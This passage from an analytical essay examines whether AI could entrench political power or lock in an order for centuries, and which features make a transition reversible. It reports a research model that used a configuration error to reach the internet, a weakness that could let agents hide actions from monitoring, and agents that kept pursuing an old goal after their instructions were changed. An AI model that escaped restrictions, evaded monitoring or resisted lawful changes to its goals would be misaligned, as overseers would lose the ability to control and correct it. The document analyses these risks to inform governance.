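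These links don't make harm inevitable. An angry electorate can make a government restrain companies, and newspapers can turn people against both. Kulveit and colleagues accept that influence can flow in any direction. They need to show that the harmful effects would outweigh the helpful ones, and for that they rely on the incentives that companies and governments have to adopt AI. They don't estimate how strong those incentives are compared with public opposition.

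Jedlička thinks they leave out most of the opposition. He expects AI to create one bloc of people whose living depends on it and another of people who have lost work or freedom because of it. The second bloc might be better organised than earlier machine-breakers, since many of its members would be skilled professionals. American screenwriters, for example, won limits on the use of AI by striking in 2023. People who expected AI to become powerful enough to stop them might also act before it did. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity", and points out that a prediction of machine rule could prove false because people believed it.

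Jedlička makes a good case that people would resist, but a weaker one that they would succeed. The British government sent about 12,000 soldiers against the Luddites and in 1812 made breaking machines punishable by death. Jedlička acknowledges that a failed uprising may strengthen the existing order for decades. The screenwriters won because the studios couldn't yet make films without them. Professionals who organised after AI had learned their work would be just as good at organising, but their employers would lose little if they walked out.

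### What else might restrain a ruler

Rivals can restrain a ruler even when ordinary people can't. In 1215, English barons forced King John to accept Magna Carta, which limited his power. Several competing AI companies might likewise prevent any one of them, or the government, from dominating the rest. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres across democratic countries and keeping the best AI available to many users. Jedlička adds that Europe, the United States and China have such different laws and traditions that they are unlikely to lose their checks on power in the same way or at the same time.

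Competition can also remove checks. A country that kept people in charge of its army might give up that safeguard for fear that an enemy's machines would react faster. Under rapid progress, Cunningham and colleagues expect, a slight technical lead could also become a large difference in power. Even rivals that restrain one another may not protect anyone else. Magna Carta did much more for barons than for the serfs who worked their land, and five companies might restrain one another for a century while all opposing higher taxes on themselves.

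AI might help citizens and courts check those in power. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer could use it to write an appeal, and a journalist could use it to search a million pages of government contracts for signs of corruption. Courts could order a ministry to record every instruction it gave its AI systems, which would be harder to do with spoken instructions between officials.

A legal challenge has already led a government to reverse an automated system it wanted to keep. From 2015, Australia used a program called Robodebt to claim money back from welfare recipients by comparing the income they had reported with an average of their yearly income. The method often produced debts that didn't exist. After a legal challenge, the government conceded in 2019 that one such debt was unlawful, and in 2020 it agreed to repay about 721 million Australian dollars. The reversal took around five years,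 although the program was far simpler than modern AI.

In that case people could understand the mistake, and the government obeyed the law. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI could make both laws and decisions too complicated for a person to follow, so that judges would need another AI to check them. The judges would then have to trust whoever built that AI. Even with better information, a court needs people to enforce its judgments. If the police were machines that answered only to the president, a citizen could prove in court that the president had broken the law, but the judge would have nobody to send to arrest him.

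Nobody has shown that these restraints would be enough. But the premise that none would work assumes that competition, courts and public opposition would all fail in many countries at once, which makes it the most doubtful of the five. It becomes more plausible the faster AI replaces people.

### Whether voters still have power over AI in 2026

American voters have recently stopped some of AI companies' plans. Cunningham and colleagues, citing *The Economist*, report that developers cancelled at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition. Projects cancelled over three years were worth 85 billion dollars. They also note that the Trump administration had favoured leaving AI companies alone but reacted differently to Mythos, a powerful model from Anthropic. They conclude that political opposition could halt an acceleration in AI even if the acceleration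 were technically possible.

The people who stopped the data centres could go to planning meetings and vote against local councillors. This formal power doesn't depend on anyone's labour, so they didn't have to strike. But opponents often worry about electricity bills, water and noise. Most aren't trying to prevent a concentration of political power, and a company can sometimes satisfy them by building somewhere else. If it builds abroad, voters lose some of their power over it.

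State legislators have kept some power over AI as well. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who reveal dangers. New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025, which takes effect in 2027.

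These laws quickly met powerful opponents. The same month, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A political fund whose backers include OpenAI's president and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had raised more than $100 million by the end of 2025. Its first target was Alex Bores, the legislator who sponsored New York's law. This is ordinary entrenchment that doesn't require advanced AI, and it shows how early those who gain from a technology begin to defend it.

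The laws and cancelled projects are good evidence that voters could still restrain AI companies in 2026. They are much weaker evidence that voters could do so later, because companies and governments at the time still needed nearly everyone they had needed ten years before. The California and New York laws also don't limit how far a government may replace its own police and officials with AI, the change that would matter most if the argument is right.

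A democracy may also choose to give up a check. The New Orleans City Council banned the city's police from using facial recognition in December 2020, then lifted much of the ban in July 2022 amid concern about violent crime. The council can restore the ban as long as the police still answer to it.

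## Whether AI could fix a political order for centuries or longer

The New Orleans council could change its mind about facial recognition because the police still took its orders. If machines did the policing and enforced a constitution that nobody could amend, a later council could not reverse such a decision. Some researchers think advanced AI could keep such an order in place for millions of years. This claim goes well beyond the fear that AI would help a ruler hold on to power, because even the most secure rulers in history have died, and their successors have changed things.

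### What lock-in means

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) gives the most careful definition of lock-in. A feature of the world becomes locked in at a particular time if there was real uncertainty about its long-run outcome beforehand, and far fewer outcomes have a non-trivial probability afterwards. These probabilities are the ones an extremely well-informed observer would assign. Suppose that before a world war, such an observer gives democracy, monarchy and one-party rule each a fair chance of prevailing, and after the war gives one-party rule a 95 per cent chance. The war has then locked in one-party rule. Human extinction also counts as a lock-in event.

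In 2020 the philosopher Toby Ord used "lock-in" for cases where key aspects of the future become almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues avoid this definition because it depends on who would do the changing. If a government builds AI officials that dislike amendments, it is hard to say whether those officials can't amend the constitution or merely won't. They admit that their own definition has a drawback, because it treats a dictator's hasty decision the same as the settled view of a thoughtful society that could still change its mind. Under their definition, a monarchy that voters could easily abolish but almost certainly never will is locked in without being irreversible.

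The philosopher William MacAskill, who wrote *Persistent Path-Dependence* for Forethought, calls this the best definition of "lock-in" he knows, but he prefers the term "persistent path-dependence". He thinks "lock-in" wrongly suggests a state nobody can leave, and he finds it hard to say what has to stay the same for a society to count as locked in. A strict test would exclude a society trapped in an endless cycle of booms and busts, while a loose one would include societies that nobody would call locked in. An event can also settle a society's course without stopping change. If either the United States or China came to dominate the world, its government might look very different after 500 years, but it could still matter which of them had won. There is also no clear line between a large reduction in uncertainty and a small one.

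MacAskill asks instead whether an event could easily have gone otherwise, whether its effects will last for a good part of civilisation's lifetime, and whether they predictably make the future better or worse. A constitution that lasted 500 years would fail the second condition if civilisation went on for a million years, though it would matter a great deal to the twenty generations who lived under it. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post by the founder of Formation Research, keeps the word "lock-in" because it is short and gets the point across, but concedes that even a precise definition is extremely hard to turn into something measurable.

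### Why past orders ended

The pharaoh Akhenaten stopped the worship of every Egyptian god except Aten and put up monuments with names like "Sturdy are the Monuments of the Sun Disc Forever". After he died, Egyptians gradually went back to their old gods and demolished many of the monuments. Finnveden and colleagues list the main reasons past orders ended and argue that advanced AI could remove each of them.

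| What ended past orders | Example | How AI might remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Death and succession | Egyptians abandoned Akhenaten's religion after he died | Digital minds don't age, and copies survive accidents |
| Rebellion | Soldiers launch a coup or let one succeed | AI soldiers and officials share the ruler's goals |
| New technology | The printing press helped Protestantism to spread | Eventually there may be no major technologies left to invent |
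| Outside rivals | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lost a war after 12 years | One government rules the world, or defence becomes much easier than attack |

It is unclear how much difference the end of ageing would make. The economist Bryan Caplan has argued that succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But Finnveden and colleagues also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer. They could both be right, because most dictators lose power before they grow old, but Stalin and Mao, who had removed most other threats, ruled until they died.

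AI would make a bigger difference if it removed several of these causes at once. MacAskill imagines Stalin training an AI to imitate his personality and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of it. No successor would then have held different views, and no officer would have joined a plot. MacAskill also expects most future citizens to be AIs. Their makers can choose what these AIs want, so a dictator could design them to support him and wouldn't need to watch them.

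### How an AI could enforce a constitution

MacAskill's main example, based on the work of Finnveden and colleagues, uses artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. Suppose a government that already dominates the world wants to keep its constitution for ever. It would take four steps:

1. Train an AGI to understand the constitution and to have its enforcement as a goal.
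2. Give the AGI the means to enforce it. The AGI might run the country itself, or the government might build all its military and police robots to obey the constitution, to stop anyone from building disloyal ones, and to consult the AGI when the constitution is unclear.
3. Store copies of the AGI in many places, so that no single accident or attack can destroy them all.
4. Start up the original AGI from time to time to check that the AGIs now enforcing the constitution still have the same goals.

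A written constitution leaves gaps because its drafters can't foresee every question, but a stored mind could answer new questions as they arise. MacAskill compares the fourth step to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton and asking what the American constitution means.

Enforcement might require a lot of surveillance, but that surveillance could become affordable. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain, so using them to watch one person constantly for a year would have cost about $88,000. Finnveden and colleagues report that the price of computing has fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. A hundredfold fall would reduce the yearly cost to $880 per person.

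Copies protect well against random damage. Suppose each copy of a file has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong in a year. If the government keeps three copies and trusts the majority, the chance that most of them are wrong is about 1 in 3,400. With seven copies it is about 1 in 3 million. But these odds hold only if the copies fail independently, and a mistake in the original would be in all seven.

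Learning is a bigger problem than storage. An AGI that governs for 200 years has to learn about a changing world, and what it learns could alter its goals even if its memory works perfectly. Finnveden and colleagues suggest resetting AGIs often and referring hard questions to fresh copies of the original. Suppose the constitution gives every family one vote, and a household of AIs asks to be counted as a family. The government could start several fresh copies, tell each the facts in a different order, and see whether they agree. If they didn't, it could pick a safe answer and forbid anyone to raise the question again. A government that feared any change could halt philosophy and technology. The possibility of stagnating in this way is part of the reason Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that an order could last for millions of years on Earth.

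Two rival countries could use the same method to enforce a treaty between their automated armies. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that such a treaty could continue even if both countries came to regret it. They would then be unable to undo it even by mutual agreement.

### Whether short terms add up to permanent rule

A ruler might not need all of this technology at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can very probably stay in power for 10 years. They use that time to make another 20 years very likely, then use those 20 to secure another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". His later post *Bootstrapping to viatopia* adds that leaders might begin by securing only their own positions and go on to fix particular laws or values, without anyone having planned it.

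Whether this works depends on how quickly the risk of collapse falls. If *r*₁ is the chance that the order collapses during its first term, *r*₂ the chance during its second, and so on, then

```
chance of lasting for ever = (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × (1 − r₃) × …
```

If no single period is certain to end in collapse, the chance that the political order lasts forever is above zero only if the risks from all periods add up to a finite total. The table compares three invented cases, each starting with a 10 per cent risk of collapse in the first ten years.

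| Time survived | Risk stays at 10% every ten years | Terms double, with a 10% risk in each | Terms double, and the risk halves each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 310 years (5 doubling terms) | 4% | 59% | 82% |
| 10,230 years (10 terms) | almost 0 | 35% | 81% |
| 1.3 million years (17 terms) | almost 0 | 17% | 81% |
| For ever | 0 | 0 | 81% |

Longer terms give the order a fair chance of lasting for thousands of years, but they don't make it permanent. If every term carries a 10 per cent risk, the order will eventually collapse. For it to be permanent, the outcome MacAskill calls "very likely" has to become more likely with each term, and quickly. In the last column, the yearly risk falls from about 1 in 100 during the first term to about 1 in 26 million during the tenth.

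A political order also could not be permanent if the risk of its ending never fell below some minimum, however small. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate by Ord that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying humanity or permanently ending civilisation this century. At that rate, an order would have only a 37 per cent chance of lasting a million years without such a disaster. But they argue that an AI civilisation would be much safer, because it could run on nuclear power if asteroid dust blocked out the sun.

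A political order would have an even chance of lasting 500 years if its risk of collapse were about 0.14 per cent a year. The average lifespan of the one-party governments in Barbara Geddes's survey suggests a risk of perhaps 4 per cent a year. AI would therefore have to cut the risk about thirtyfold, a far smaller reduction than permanence would require.

The same arithmetic applies to good uses of the idea. *Bootstrapping to viatopia* suggests that a leading country could pause AI development for a month, use the time to think, and extend the pause if it needed longer. If each monthly renewal had a 90 per cent chance of passing, the pause would have a 28 per cent chance of surviving twelve renewals. A long pause would be likely only if each month of thinking made the next renewal more likely to pass.

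### Whether the AI would stay loyal

Nobody yet knows how to give an advanced AI a goal and be sure that the AI will keep it. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge this, but think a dominant government would face an easier version of the problem. It wouldn't need AI more intelligent than people. It could spend years examining each system, and could ban faster systems that it trusted less. The AI's values wouldn't have to match the ruler's exactly, because a ruler might prefer one imperfect handover to a new one in every generation.

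This is a good reply for a government that already dominates the world. A government still competing for dominance would have less time to examine its AI systems and might have to rely on whatever it had. Any hidden flaw in those systems could then carry over into the permanent order.

Experiments on current AI agents suggest how their goals can drift. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told agents to maximise the profits of a fictional hedge fund, then repeatedly sent them messages pressing them to reduce emissions instead. Over 30 rounds, an older model, GPT-4o-mini, drifted away from its goal, but the newer models hardly did. When newer models took over after GPT-4o-mini had drifted, several of them, including Qwen3-235B, continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently went back to maximising profits.

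This is a problem for the plan to check AGIs against their original. A newly started original has to learn what has happened since its creation, and if it learns from records that drifted AGIs have written, it may drift too. In another test, Menon and colleagues rewrote an agent's instructions partway through, changing its goal from pursuing profit to minimising emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. An AGI with the same fault might keep enforcing an old constitution after citizens had lawfully amended it, producing a lock-in that nobody intended.

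These agents got their goals from written instructions, whereas the AGI in MacAskill's example would get its goal through training. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and a few dozen rounds of simulated trading can't show what an AI would do over centuries. But the results suggest that passing one test of loyalty is weak evidence of loyalty under other conditions. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026), which tested agents on realistic programming tasks, also suggests this. It identified three likely causes of drift: how well an instruction fitted the model's values, outside pressure, and how much earlier material the agent had accumulated.

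*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because secret police can't frighten a program into confessing as they can a dissident. If governments can't reliably align AI agents, some agents will break the law or undermine the regime, while citizens who have lost their work to AI grow angrier. This is a plausible account of how a dictator could fail, but it doesn't show that citizens would regain control. Finnveden and colleagues think that if people keep building more capable AI without solving alignment, misaligned AI systems will most likely rule the world. That outcome could be as permanent as a dictatorship, and worse for everyone, including the dictator.

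Reliable alignment wouldn't protect people from a badly chosen goal. If the people who wrote the constitution had overlooked some terrible injustice, a loyal AGI would preserve it. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), MacAskill argued against trying to lock in today's best guesses about the ideal future, because they may contain errors that nobody can yet see. This is a strong reason not to build such an institution, but it doesn't show that building one is impossible.

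### Rivals and constant change

MacAskill argues that history's constant flux doesn't rule out something lasting for a million years, just as a roulette wheel is unpredictable while it spins but the ball always settles. Finnveden and colleagues add that if society has some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will eventually enter one. If that chance is 1 in 1,000 a year, there is a 63 per cent chance that it will happen within 1,000 years.

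But that calculation shows only that society would enter a stable state, not that it would stay there. If the chance of leaving were also 1 in 1,000 a year, society would be in a stable state only half the time in the long run. If the chance of leaving were ten times smaller, it would be in one 91 per cent of the time. The roulette comparison therefore works only if AI removes the causes that ended earlier political orders.

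Rivals are probably the hardest cause of political change to remove. The economist Robin Hanson argued in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022) that immortality neither keeps a mind's values stable nor gives it control of the world. Companies, cities and nations can outlive any person, yet their values often change a great deal. Software doesn't age, but it stops working properly unless people maintain it. Hanson thought MacAskill's story required one power to pull far ahead of everyone else very suddenly, which he considered unlikely. His examples are less convincing against the AGI that enforces a constitution, because that AGI could be restarted and asked whether the institution has strayed, while a company can't bring back its founder to ask the same question.

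Karnofsky, in *Weak point in “most important century”*, agrees that technology is less likely to end competition between societies than to end ageing or disorder. He thinks competition could still end if one country gained an overwhelming lead, if the great powers divided up space by treaty, or if settlements in space turned out to be much easier to defend than to attack. Even if competition continued, digital beings that worked constantly and fought hard for resources might gradually outcompete and replace all others. Nobody would have chosen that future, but it would count as lock-in under Finnveden and colleagues' definition.

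Attempts to prevent a bad lock-in carry a similar danger. In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill proposed a "long reflection", a period, perhaps centuries long, in which people would be safe enough to work out what future they wanted. Hanson objected that any authority strong enough to hold back competition for that long could impose its own values. MacAskill had acknowledged part of this difficulty, writing that people may need to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values.

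### Rulers who change their minds

A dictator might also give up power or reconsider what he wants. Finnveden and colleagues accept that almost no one may want to build an institution whose goals they could never change. A ruler who keeps the right to amend the constitution can correct his mistakes, but he also makes the order less stable. If an immortal ruler had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of abandoning his constitution, the constitution would have a 37 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000. To make it likely to last much longer, he would need to become less likely to change his mind or give up the power to act on it.

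MacAskill thinks some rulers might try to make their rule permanent. A fanatic who could edit his own mind might remove his ability to doubt. Others might fear that a later regime would destroy everything they valued, and decide that leaving the future open was irresponsible. Long lives would also give selfish rulers a reason to plan further ahead. But most rulers who want to stay in power don't also want to bind themselves, and an order that its ruler can still change is much less certain to last.

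### How much may be settled this century

MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI taking power from people. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. If there were only two possible futures, one good and one bad, and each were equally likely today, a fall of a third would change their probabilities from 50% each to about 79% and 21%. That would be an enormous change for one century, but it would still leave much for later generations to decide.

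The figure is his personal judgement, and he says he isn't confident that the events it depends on will happen. In *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, Forethought's summary of the essay, he gives a more than 1 in 3 chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, will begin within ten years. Without one, the technologies he describes might arrive slowly enough for people to prepare.

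Finnveden and colleagues argue mainly that lasting institutions are feasible, and say little about how likely anyone is to build them. Leaving aside possible encounters with aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years. They know of no convincing objection to complete stability, but say they can't rule out every way an AI's goals might drift. Karnofsky is "far from confident" in his reasoning about lock-in. He thinks this century could be the most important in history even without lock-in, because it may be the last in which humans are the main force in world events.

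## The features of a transition that decide whether it can be undone

A minister who buys an AI system this year needs to know whether her successors could remove it ten years from now. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, changing it is slow and expensive. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, repeats his example of the car. In 1908 engineers could easily have altered its design, but nobody could foresee the air pollution it would cause.

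Collingridge doubted that better forecasts would help, so he advised people to make decisions they could easily correct. A mistake should be quick and cheap to discover, do little harm in the meantime, and be cheap to fix. According to Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, he also recommended keeping several options open and choosing technologies that work tolerably well even if they turn out to be the wrong choice. His warning signs were long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle.

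A data centre shows all of these signs, while a tax office's subscription to an AI service shows almost none. But the office could become unable to drop the service if its clerks retired, so the signs are incomplete. They also take little account of politics. *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes much of the difficulty of controlling a technology late to groups that have formed around it and want it to continue.

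Flexibility also costs money. Many small power stations are easier to replace than one large one, but their electricity may cost more. Croy objected that if nobody can foresee a technology's harms, nobody can tell how much flexibility is worth buying. He thought people usually know something about a technology's effects, since those of the electric car in 1990 were much easier to predict than those of the car in 1908. He concluded that some, but not necessarily all, of the options under development should be easy to correct. This is a sensible amendment, since a welfare agency buying AI today can learn from Australia's Robodebt which errors to look for, even though it can't foresee them all.

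### Seven features and how to observe them

Whether society can adapt to a change or undo it depends mainly on seven features. Each has a test that people could apply before the change is complete.

1. How fast the change is compared with the pace of adjustment. Quiggin and Horowitz showed that adjustment costs rise more than in proportion to speed. The test is to compare yearly rates, such as the rate at which an occupation shrinks and the rate at which its workers retire.
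2. Whether the change levels off. A single shock fades, but a steady stream of shocks leaves a standing loss, as the invented example about national income showed. The test is whether the number of tasks newly handed to AI is falling from year to year.
3. Whether the old capacity survives. Even a few remaining clerks can train others, as the earlier example showed. The test is to switch the system off for a week and see how much of the work people can do.
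4. Whether the losers keep bargaining power. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, elites gave up power to people who could threaten them. The test, adapted from *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of research on control over AI, is to trace a particular complaint to a named official and then to a change in practice. An advisory panel fails this test if its findings never reach the people who control the contract.
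5. Whether the winners can block reversal. A supplier may be willing to spend nearly all the profit from a contract on keeping it. The test is to list everyone who would lose from reversal and check whether any of them has a veto.
6. How many independent centres of power remain. Competing parties, courts and companies give opponents somewhere to turn. The test is to count the organisations that could refuse an order or offer an alternative without anyone's permission. Three ministries that rely on one company's model count as one if the company could switch them all off.
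7. Whether the change lapses unless someone renews it. Most laws stay in force until somebody repeals them. The test is to ask what happens on a particular date if nobody does anything.

How fast a change happens and whether it levels off mostly determine whether adjustment costs fade. The other five features mostly determine whether people can reverse the change. Some features affect both. A fast change is harder to reverse because an office may come to depend on a system before anyone audits it, and people who lose out but have bargaining power can win compensation even if they can't reverse the change.

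Whether a disruption levels off depends partly on whether AI progress does. In a model by Cunningham and colleagues, if researchers and computing power stay fixed, progress slows when a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms raises the rate of further improvement by less than 1 per cent, and accelerates when it raises that rate by more. In industries from farming to semiconductors, the increase has been well below 1 per cent without AI's help. AI's help with research could raise that figure, while shortages of data or computing power could lower it again.

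Good institutional design may help with some features more than others. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) compared six cases of AI governance and found that the design of institutions seemed to affect how easy correction was. Protecting people from domination looked harder, and the difficulty grew as the gap widened between the system's abilities and people's ability to judge it. Six cases can't show that AI causes this difficulty, because it may be hard to restrain anyone who has been given power.

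### Five changes that AI could bring

The table applies the features to five changes in a rich democracy, assuming that AI keeps improving and nobody takes special precautions. The entries are judgements about what is likely, and a particular country could differ.

| Feature | Clerical job loss | AI in welfare administration | AI surveillance | Concentrated ownership of computing power | Automated police or armies |
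|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | May outpace retirement | Installed faster than appeals reach court | Fast, because one government can order it | Limited by construction of data centres | Slow to buy, but rivals may force the pace |
| Levels off? | Yes, when few clerical tasks remain | Yes, when AI handles every claim | Unclear, since there is always more to watch | Only if extra computing power stops paying | Yes, but perhaps only when few people remain |
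| Old capacity | Fades as clerks retire | Fades as caseworkers leave | Ordinary policing survives for some time | Rivals must build new capacity | Lost when the last trained people leave |
| Losers' bargaining power | They can vote, but strikes lose force | Weak, except in court | Shrinks as surveillance improves | Large customers and governments have some | Very little if machines obey one commander |
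| Winners' power to block | Moderate and spread over many employers | Moderate: the supplier and the budget office | Strong: the police and whoever directs them | Strong: a few very rich firms | Extreme: whoever controls the force |
| Centres of power | Many employers | One agency, plus courts | Few, unless police forces are separate | A few firms and chip suppliers | One, unless the law divides command |
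| Lapses? | No | When the contract ends | Only if the law says so | Hardware wears out, ownership doesn't | Only if the law or budget says so |

Clerical job loss is rapid, so its adjustment costs could be high. But no single employer can prevent the others from hiring people again. The main obstacle to reversal is that most employers probably wouldn't find rehiring profitable.

Welfare administration is easier to correct than it looks if the agency keeps some caseworkers. *Who Can Change Course?* lists several options that don't require a full return to the old system. An agency could modify the AI, change supplier, go back to simpler technology for part of the work, or end one use of AI while keeping the service running. The difficulty is that the people the AI harms are often poor, and each may think she is the only one affected.

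Concentrated computing power depends on buildings, electricity and a long supply chain. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, describes this dependence as a source of entrenchment. But Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) points out that essential parts of the supply chain are in Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, which could therefore bargain with the leading AI country. It suggests that democratic allies of the United States strengthen this bargaining position by building more chip factories and data centres. Their bargaining power would shrink if the leading country learned to make the chips itself.

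Surveillance and automated force differ from the other features because they can be used to remove them. A company that owns data centres can pay lobbyists, but a government with loyal machine police can arrest people who organise against it. Bargaining power, rival organisations and the laws that set an end date may then disappear together. The best time to act is therefore before the system is complete. Governments could, for instance, buy military AI from several suppliers, as Forethought recommends, and divide command of it among institutions. Collingridge's dilemma is less severe here than usual, because people already know what a loyal police force can do for a dictator.

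### Four technologies that people tried to undo

Ozone-depleting chemicals are the most successful case. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases used in refrigerators and spray cans could destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut production, and by 1996 rich countries had ended nearly all production of the main gases. DuPont, the largest producer, had resisted regulation but promised in 1988 to stop making the gases. It could sell substitutes, so it had less to lose from a ban. The treaty gave poorer countries extra time and money, and it required regular reviews of the evidence, which led governments to tighten it several times. Undoing the effects of the gases is taking much longer than ending their use did. Scientists don't expect the ozone over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level until about 2066.

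Leaded petrol took far longer to phase out, although substitutes existed. It went on sale in 1923, and the last country to sell it for cars, Algeria, stopped in 2021. Part of the delay came from a shortage of independent experts. Genus and Stirling describe the "Kehoe problem", named after the scientist who dominated research on lead in the 1930s and whose findings set a mistaken limit for safe exposure. The lead industry paid for much of his work. American sales began to fall in the 1970s, when carmakers fitted catalytic converters, which lead ruins. This gave a powerful industry its own reason to want lead removed from petrol. The phase-out did not reverse the brain damage that lead had already caused in children.

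Germany's exit from nuclear power succeeded even though reactors show all of Collingridge's warning signs. The government agreed on a phase-out with the power companies in 2000, extended the reactors' lives in 2010, and reversed that extension within months of the Fukushima accident. The last three reactors closed in April 2023. Nuclear power supplied about a fifth of Germany's electricity in 2010, so other sources could replace it, though some of them burned coal. Opponents of nuclear power could vote, and the state paid the companies about 2.4 billion euros in compensation. Reversing a change can also make it harder to return to what was abandoned. Bringing nuclear power back would now be harder than keeping it would have been, because the owners are dismantling the plants and many of the staff have left.

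Car-centred cities have been the hardest to change. In the 1970s Dutch protesters stopped several plans to drive wide roads through old neighbourhoods, and cities later built networks of cycle paths. The Dutch now make more than a quarter of their trips by bicycle. Much of the old capacity had survived there, because the cities were still compact and many people still cycled. In an American suburb built for cars, the nearest shop may be several miles away, and a cycle path wouldn't bring it closer. Most voters there also benefit from the current arrangement, because they own cars and homes that depend on cars. They can block reversal by voting against it, without any lobbying, which is hard to object to on democratic grounds.

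These cases support most of the features, but they suggest a change to the test for old capacity. People replaced the harmful technology with another way of doing the same job, rather than going back to, say, the refrigerators of 1920. This was easier for a gas than for the layout of a city. For AI, the test should therefore be whether anything else could do the work, including a different AI. The four cases can't show how much each feature matters. They are also a poor guide to surveillance, because surveillance technology, unlike a refrigerant, can help its owners identify the people campaigning against it.

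### What AI developers reversed in 2026

AI companies changed course several times in 2026. OpenAI, for example, paused training of its most capable models in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October with internet access blocked. The company had used teams of AI agents to look for ways out of the new restrictions, and says it fixed the flaws they found. On 22 October two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, disclosed further weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

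OpenAI also halted the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September because its researchers had safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

Anthropic weakened its commitment to pausing and later paused some of its work. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that in February the company dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the whole industry should slow down so that work on preventing risks could keep up. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models and postponed the early training of its next one from November to January.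 Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that he called the delay a precaution rather than a response to any particular danger.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to help develop later ones. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026), which attributes the difference to competition and investor pressure. The same report says METR found that AI was making Anthropic's models improve almost twice as fast. If so, a 14-day wait gives up about as much progress as Anthropic would have made in 28 days without AI's help.

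These decisions show that a company can stop quickly while it still controls a system and few outsiders depend on it, but they are weak evidence that a change can be undone once it has spread. GPT-6.1 Astra had no customers, whereas withdrawing a model that thousands of offices used every day would disrupt their work. The companies also made these decisions themselves, so the public gained no power to repeat them. Outsiders can place little reliance on a pledge that a company can drop when its rivals catch up.

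The pauses also end by default. Anthropic's delay runs until January, and Amodei says the company will extend it if progress on safety is unsatisfactory, but somebody must argue for the extension while competitors continue. If training required approval from an independent body, anyone who wanted to resume would have to justify it. Amodei has called for mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed outside organisations, and these bodies could provide this approval if they had the power to refuse it. He rejects a complete halt because he considers it infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first.

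### How slowly to adopt what may be hard to undo

Companies can delay a technology, but society also has to decide how quickly to adopt it. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model (*American Economic Review: Insights*, September 2024), each year without a disaster makes society more confident that a new technology is safe, so society should adopt it one sector at a time, starting where the technology could do the least harm.

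Their numerical example starts with a 20 per cent chance that a disaster is coming. If it is, it arrives after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors using the new technology could not then return to the old one, and the damage in each would be between one and five times what the new technology produces there. After 20 years without a disaster, the planner puts the chance that one is still to come at 8 per cent, and after 40 years at about 3 per cent.

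The old technology improves by 2 per cent a year. The table, calculated from their formula, shows the share of sectors that should have adopted the new technology if no disaster has happened.

| Years | New technology improves by 2.6% a year | New technology improves by 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | less than 1% |
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 100% | 58% |
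| 60 | 100% | 100% |

Adoption starts slowly and then speeds up. The faster technology starts earlier but takes longer to reach every sector, because it could do more damage. If the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, a faster technology should instead spread faster, though still gradually.

Making reversal easier would let society adopt the technology sooner. If a disaster left only a tenth of the sectors unable to switch back, instead of half, the slower technology could reach every sector after about 22 years instead of 43. The wages of a few reserve clerks might therefore pay for themselves, because society could safely start using AI earlier.

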